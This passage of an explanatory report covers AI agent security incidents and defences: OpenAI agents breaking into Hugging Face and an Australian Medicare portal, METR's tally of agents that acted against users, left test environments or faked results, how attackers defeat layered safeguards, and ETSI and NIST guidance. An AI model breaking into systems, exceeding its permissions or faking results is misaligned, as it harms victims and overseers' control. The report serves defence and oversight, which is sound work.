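OpenAI resumed work in stages, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company first stopped its most capable models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters. It then restored a more restricted way to run code and decided for each project whether work could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models intended for release. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September, after the large run had restarted.

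OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation of the activity it covers. Outside experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimate that the computation for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The cost of the delayed research is unknown.

OpenAI also built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets placed around them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can repair a model that has already learned such behaviour, because Astra is a different model. A model may also behave well in a test that resembles a known incident and badly in a new situation.

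Changing the model's instructions and supporting software also helped. In preliminary experiments, using those from OpenAI's programming product reduced attempts to compromise other systems to less than one percent of the earlier rate. OpenAI could presumably have used them during the July tests, although those tests were meant to measure what the models could do with few restrictions.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or whether its planned repairs were adequate, so most of the evidence on those questions comes from OpenAI.

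### The Medicare delay

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June, and nobody noticed. The agent was researching medical spending when it retrieved some non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from e-mails and text messages released to parliament:

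| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after a review of old test and training runs | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails the agency's public address for security tips | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the e-mail in a daily check | About 36 hours |
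| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 4 days |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents nine days after they first broke in, and told the Australian agency after 83 days. Most of this difference probably comes from how each attack was discovered. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and published a description that OpenAI could match with its own findings. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to find the break-in among billions of old runs.

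Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when OpenAI already knew about the break-in. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report on a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained that staff had treated the break-in as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts to discuss it with. He called this response inadequate and said that OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and had told the state government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

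After a break-in, sending the victim a short, incomplete warning early is usually better than sending a thorough report a month later. Only the victim can check its own systems and close the flaw, which stays open to other attackers in the meantime. The drawback is that an early report may contain mistakes, and the victim may spend time on a false alarm.

The dispute has led to plans for new rules. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. They include a deadline for reporting breaches and other harm caused by AI, though its length is still unclear. Companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which should give them less reason to stay silent. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí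 po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies will also have to report misaligned behaviour by models, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

A deadline for responding to a breach usually starts only when someone discovers the breach, so it gives developers little reason to look for old ones. But Anthropic's representative told the Sydney hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the attack on Hugging Face and found no similar break-ins to Australian government services.

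### Disclosing a flaw in a model

Software developers have an established process for handling newly discovered flaws. The finder tells the developer privately, the developer prepares a fix, and the public learns which versions are affected. OpenAI followed this process for the package server, JFrog's Artifactory. It reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July and later helped test the fixes.

The usual way of reporting software flaws works less well for AI models. A report on a PyTorch flaw can state that version 2.6.0 fixes it, and anyone can check which version they have. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in 20, stop working when the developer changes the model's standing instructions, and work again when reworded. A useful report therefore has to include the model's version, its instructions and settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. When the developer announces a fix,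 it should give the new success rate and say whether testers were allowed to adapt the attack.

Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak lets other researchers check the claim but also lets attackers copy it. The same technique may work on several companies' models, so a fix by one company doesn't make publication safe for the others. Companies also need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

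METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents involving autonomous agents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Investigators can learn what the agents did from logs of the attack on Hugging Face, but they need the training records to find out which training tasks had rewarded similar behaviour.

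## Combining the strategies: shared failures and residual risk

Investigations after an attack take time, and some losses are permanent, so a company needs to estimate before deployment how much harm its controls will fail to prevent. Security engineers call this the *residual risk*. All three strategies reduce it, and multiplication shows how much each contributes.

### Estimating the remaining loss

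expected yearly loss = attempts × chance that an attack fools the model × chance that detection misses it × loss per success

Avoidance lowers the second factor, detection lowers the third, and limitation and recovery lower the fourth. The table applies the formula to the e-mail assistant using figures that are all invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Model fooled | Detection misses | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
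|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers reuse known attacks | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Attackers adapt to the defences | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | $50,000 | $40.5 million |
| Attackers adapt, but permissions cap the loss | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | $500 | $405,000 |

The jump to 90 percent is pessimistic but plausible, since adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. In the last row, the model and the detector are nearly useless, yet the company loses less than in the first row. Ordinary code enforces the cap, so an attacker can't raise it by rewording a message.

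A cap can still have a gap, as Microsoft found with EchoLeak. Suppose one successful attack in 100 gets around the cap and causes the full $50,000 of harm. The average loss per success is then

0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $995

This nearly doubles the yearly loss, to about $806,000. Once a cap is in place, the company may gain more by looking for gaps in the cap than by improving its filter.

The value of each control also depends on the others. A better filter that cuts the miss rate from 90 to 80 percent saves $4.5 million a year without the cap, but only $45,000 with it. If a company buys the filter first and restricts permissions later, the filter may no longer pay for itself.

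### The assumption of independence

The third factor should be the chance that detection misses an attack that has already fooled the model. Companies usually know only how often the detector misses attacks in general. The two rates are equal if the model and the detector fail independently, but if the same messages tend to fool both, a company that uses the general rate will underestimate the loss.

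Let *p* be the chance that an attack fools the model, *m* the chance that the detector misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two failures. Then

P(both fail) = pm + ρ√(p(1 − p)m(1 − m))

With *p* and *m* both at 10 percent, independent failures coincide in 1 percent of attempts. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to 1.9 percent and increases the yearly loss from $500,000 to $950,000. At a correlation of 1, the detector misses exactly the attacks that fool the model, so the yearly loss is $5 million, the same as with no detector.

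A company can check for shared failures by running the same attacks against both layers. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, allows a rough check of human testers and an automated classifier. The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands overall. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught six. Some dangerous commands probably look routine to both people and classifiers.

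### Why learned layers fail together

Two learned layers of defense are likely to share more weaknesses than a person and a classifier, because developers often train models and filters on similar collections of known attacks. An attack unlike those examples may get past both, and a third filter trained on the same examples may not help much.

The layers may also come from the same *base model*, the general model that developers adapt for particular tasks. A filter adapted from the assistant's model may make the same mistakes as the assistant. If the base model is public, an attacker can test attacks on a copy.

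Combined defenses are even weaker when an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose one wording in 100 gets past the model's training and one in 100 gets past the filter, independently. An attacker who tries wordings at random needs 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. An attacker who knows which layer blocked each attempt can work on one layer at a time and might need only about 200, provided that the two solutions still work when combined.

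*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, found that layered safeguards blocked the standard attacks tried on a set of harmful requests, but an attack designed for such safeguards succeeded on 71 percent of the same requests.

The researchers recommend making all refusals look alike, whichever layer produced them. They also suggest running every check even after one has raised an alarm, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one it was. The extra checks use more computation, and uniform refusals make it harder for an honest employee to find out why the assistant blocked a message. To make practicing on a copy less useful to attackers, the researchers advise developers to keep safeguard models and closely related models private, and to train them on data that outsiders don't have.

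The company can also choose layers that work in different ways. A rule in ordinary code that limits who may receive a file doesn't depend on how persuasive a message is, so it shouldn't fail just because the model and the filter did. The rule may still have bugs of its own.

### What extra layers still add

Layers that fail together can still be worth having. McKenzie and colleagues' best attack on layered safeguards succeeded less often than an existing attack on the same model without safeguards. Each layer takes work to bypass, and altering a message to get past a filter may make it less effective at manipulating the model.

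Layers also increase the resources an attacker needs. In FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, universal jailbreaks took few resources to find for the weakest, while searches using far more resources found none for the two strongest. Needing more resources can reduce the number of attempts, the first factor in the formula, because some attackers will give up or choose an easier target.

Making attacks more expensive and capping the loss from each one reinforce each other. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop, the company caps its loss at $500 per successful attack, and the attacker gains no more than the company loses. Without the cap, a single success could cover the attacker's costs. With it, the attack must succeed at least 20 times, and each success gives the company another chance to detect it.

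The extra time helps only if the defenders use it. They can spot an attack from its failed attempts if somebody reads the logs, and regular updates can make an attacker's work obsolete. But if nobody changes the defences, an attacker can spend months developing a method and then use it against every company with the same product. The added time and expense are also a weak deterrent to a government or criminal group that wants one particular file.

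### ETSI: what organisations must do and what they should do

Current guidance on AI security calls for all three strategies, some more firmly than others. The European standards organisation ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists the specification's 13 principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models. ETSI then turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it.

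In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The requirements bind only organisations that have agreed to follow the standard or are subject to a law or contract that refers to it. The table groups some of the main provisions by strategy, though ETSI arranges them differently.

| Strategy | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding vulnerabilities | Design the system to withstand attacks; document the sources of public training data; test before release | Use independent security testers; record the address and date of each web page collected |
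| Detecting attacks | Log the actions of the system and its users | Analyse the logs for anomalies; monitor the system's performance and, where useful, its internal states |
| Limiting harm and recovering | Grant only the permissions the system needs; write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Make sure that the operator can restore a known good state; help users during and after an incident |

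The requirements for detection are the weakest. A company has to keep logs but is only advised to analyse them, so it could comply and yet learn about an attack from a customer. The logs would still help it reconstruct what happened.

The requirement to withstand attacks is much weaker than it sounds, because the standard sets no success rate that would count as withstanding them. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation applies controls. Under a more practical rule, developers who can't resolve a security threat must tell the organisations that operate the system, which must then tell users. For example, the vendor of the e-mail assistant's model would have to tell the company that prompt injection remains possible, and the company would have to tell its employees.

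Two other requirements address weaknesses in common safeguards. Organisations that rely on human oversight to control a risk have to develop and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work, so a confirmation button alone probably wouldn't be enough. Developers also have to manage the risk from abilities the system doesn't need. If the e-mail assistant only handles text but its model can also read images, the company should consider switching off image reading.

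### NIST: voluntary guidance, partly unfinished

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several documents on AI security, but none imposes requirements on companies. Its 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks and defences and explains the limitations of the defences. A company can use it as a checklist of threats, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

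NIST is also adapting its general, voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. It follows the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The last four roughly correspond to Sommerville's three strategies, while the first two concern how an organisation assigns responsibility and finds out what it has to protect.

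The draft is meant to help organisations decide which security outcomes matter most, but it isn't final. At a January 2026 workshop on how to improve it, participants raised the need for consistent terms and for guidance based on specific risks, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. Comments were still under review in mid-November 2026, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term for AI that federal agencies must use under an executive order from September 2026.

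On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published more specific advice, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the operators' controls. The practices therefore include minimal permissions, single-use infrastructure and strict lists of permitted network connections.

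The practices cover agents that take harmful actions without being instructed to, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because in those cases the agent is following an attacker's instruction. The company with the e-mail assistant could still use much of the advice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should test their monitors as well as their agents, and check after an incident that logging, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work before restarting anything. A company that relies on several layers needs these checks because one layer can fail unnoticed while the others hold.

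On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing the identities and permissions of AI agents. They call for temporary, minimal access and for keeping what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

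NIST also plans to revise its general guide to handling security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a proposed part on cyberattacks involving AI and a possible second part on misuse and malfunctions, in which systems cause harm even though nobody broke into them.

ETSI, NIST and Britain's NCSC all advise limiting what an AI system can do, whatever protections the model has. But their recommendations aren't independent, because David C of NCSC organises his advice around ETSI's specification, and ETSI cites earlier NIST and NCSC documents. The adaptive tests and incidents such as the attack on Datadog support the advice more strongly than this agreement does.

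### When the remaining risk is too high

ETSI requires organisations to assess the security risks while they are still deciding whether to create an AI system. It is easiest to decide against the system then, because no employee depends on it yet. David C warns that adopting AI systems without first considering these risks could resemble the history of SQL injection. Websites adopted databases before most developers had dealt with that weakness, and about a decade of break-ins followed before safer methods became normal.

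A simple test is to assume that every attack fools the model and escapes detection. With the permissions capped, the e-mail assistant would then lose

1,000 × 1 × 1 × $500 = $500,000

a year, and without the cap, $50 million. If the company could bear the first figure, its decision doesn't depend on uncertain claims about the model or the filter. If it could bear the loss only when a learned layer works as advertised, it is relying on the part of the system that it understands least.

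This decision should take into account the largest possible loss as well as the average. A 1 percent chance each year of losing $40 million has an expected cost of $400,000 a year, about the same as in the capped example. But a company worth $10 million could survive many small losses and still be ruined by the large one. Some losses, such as a patient's death or the release of a witness's address, can't reasonably be given a dollar value. In such cases the company should leave the model out, or at least remove the ability that could cause the loss.

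But working without the assistant is risky too, because employees also fall for fraudulent messages. If 2 percent of the 1,000 malicious messages fooled someone and each success cost $50,000, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, more than with the capped assistant. Employees might also paste company mail into a public chatbot that nobody monitors. It would be a mistake to reject the assistant for its remaining risk without estimating the risk of the existing process.

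Even if employees and the model would lose the same amount on average, the model could lose more in a single day. A trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, whereas a message that fools the model may work on every copy of it within minutes. The company should therefore compare losses on the worst plausible day as well as in the average year. If it can, it should apply the same payment cap to both options, because a cap limits losses whether an employee or the model is deceived.

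Deciding whether to use a model is hardest where permissions can't limit the harm, as when a hospital considers one that helps with diagnosis. Patients may otherwise wait months for a specialist or be misdiagnosed by a tired doctor, but someone who tampers with the model's training data or the scans could cause errors that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. A hospital with enough specialists can do without the model, but one with none may reasonably accept more risk, especially if a doctor can check the most dangerous diagnoses independently.
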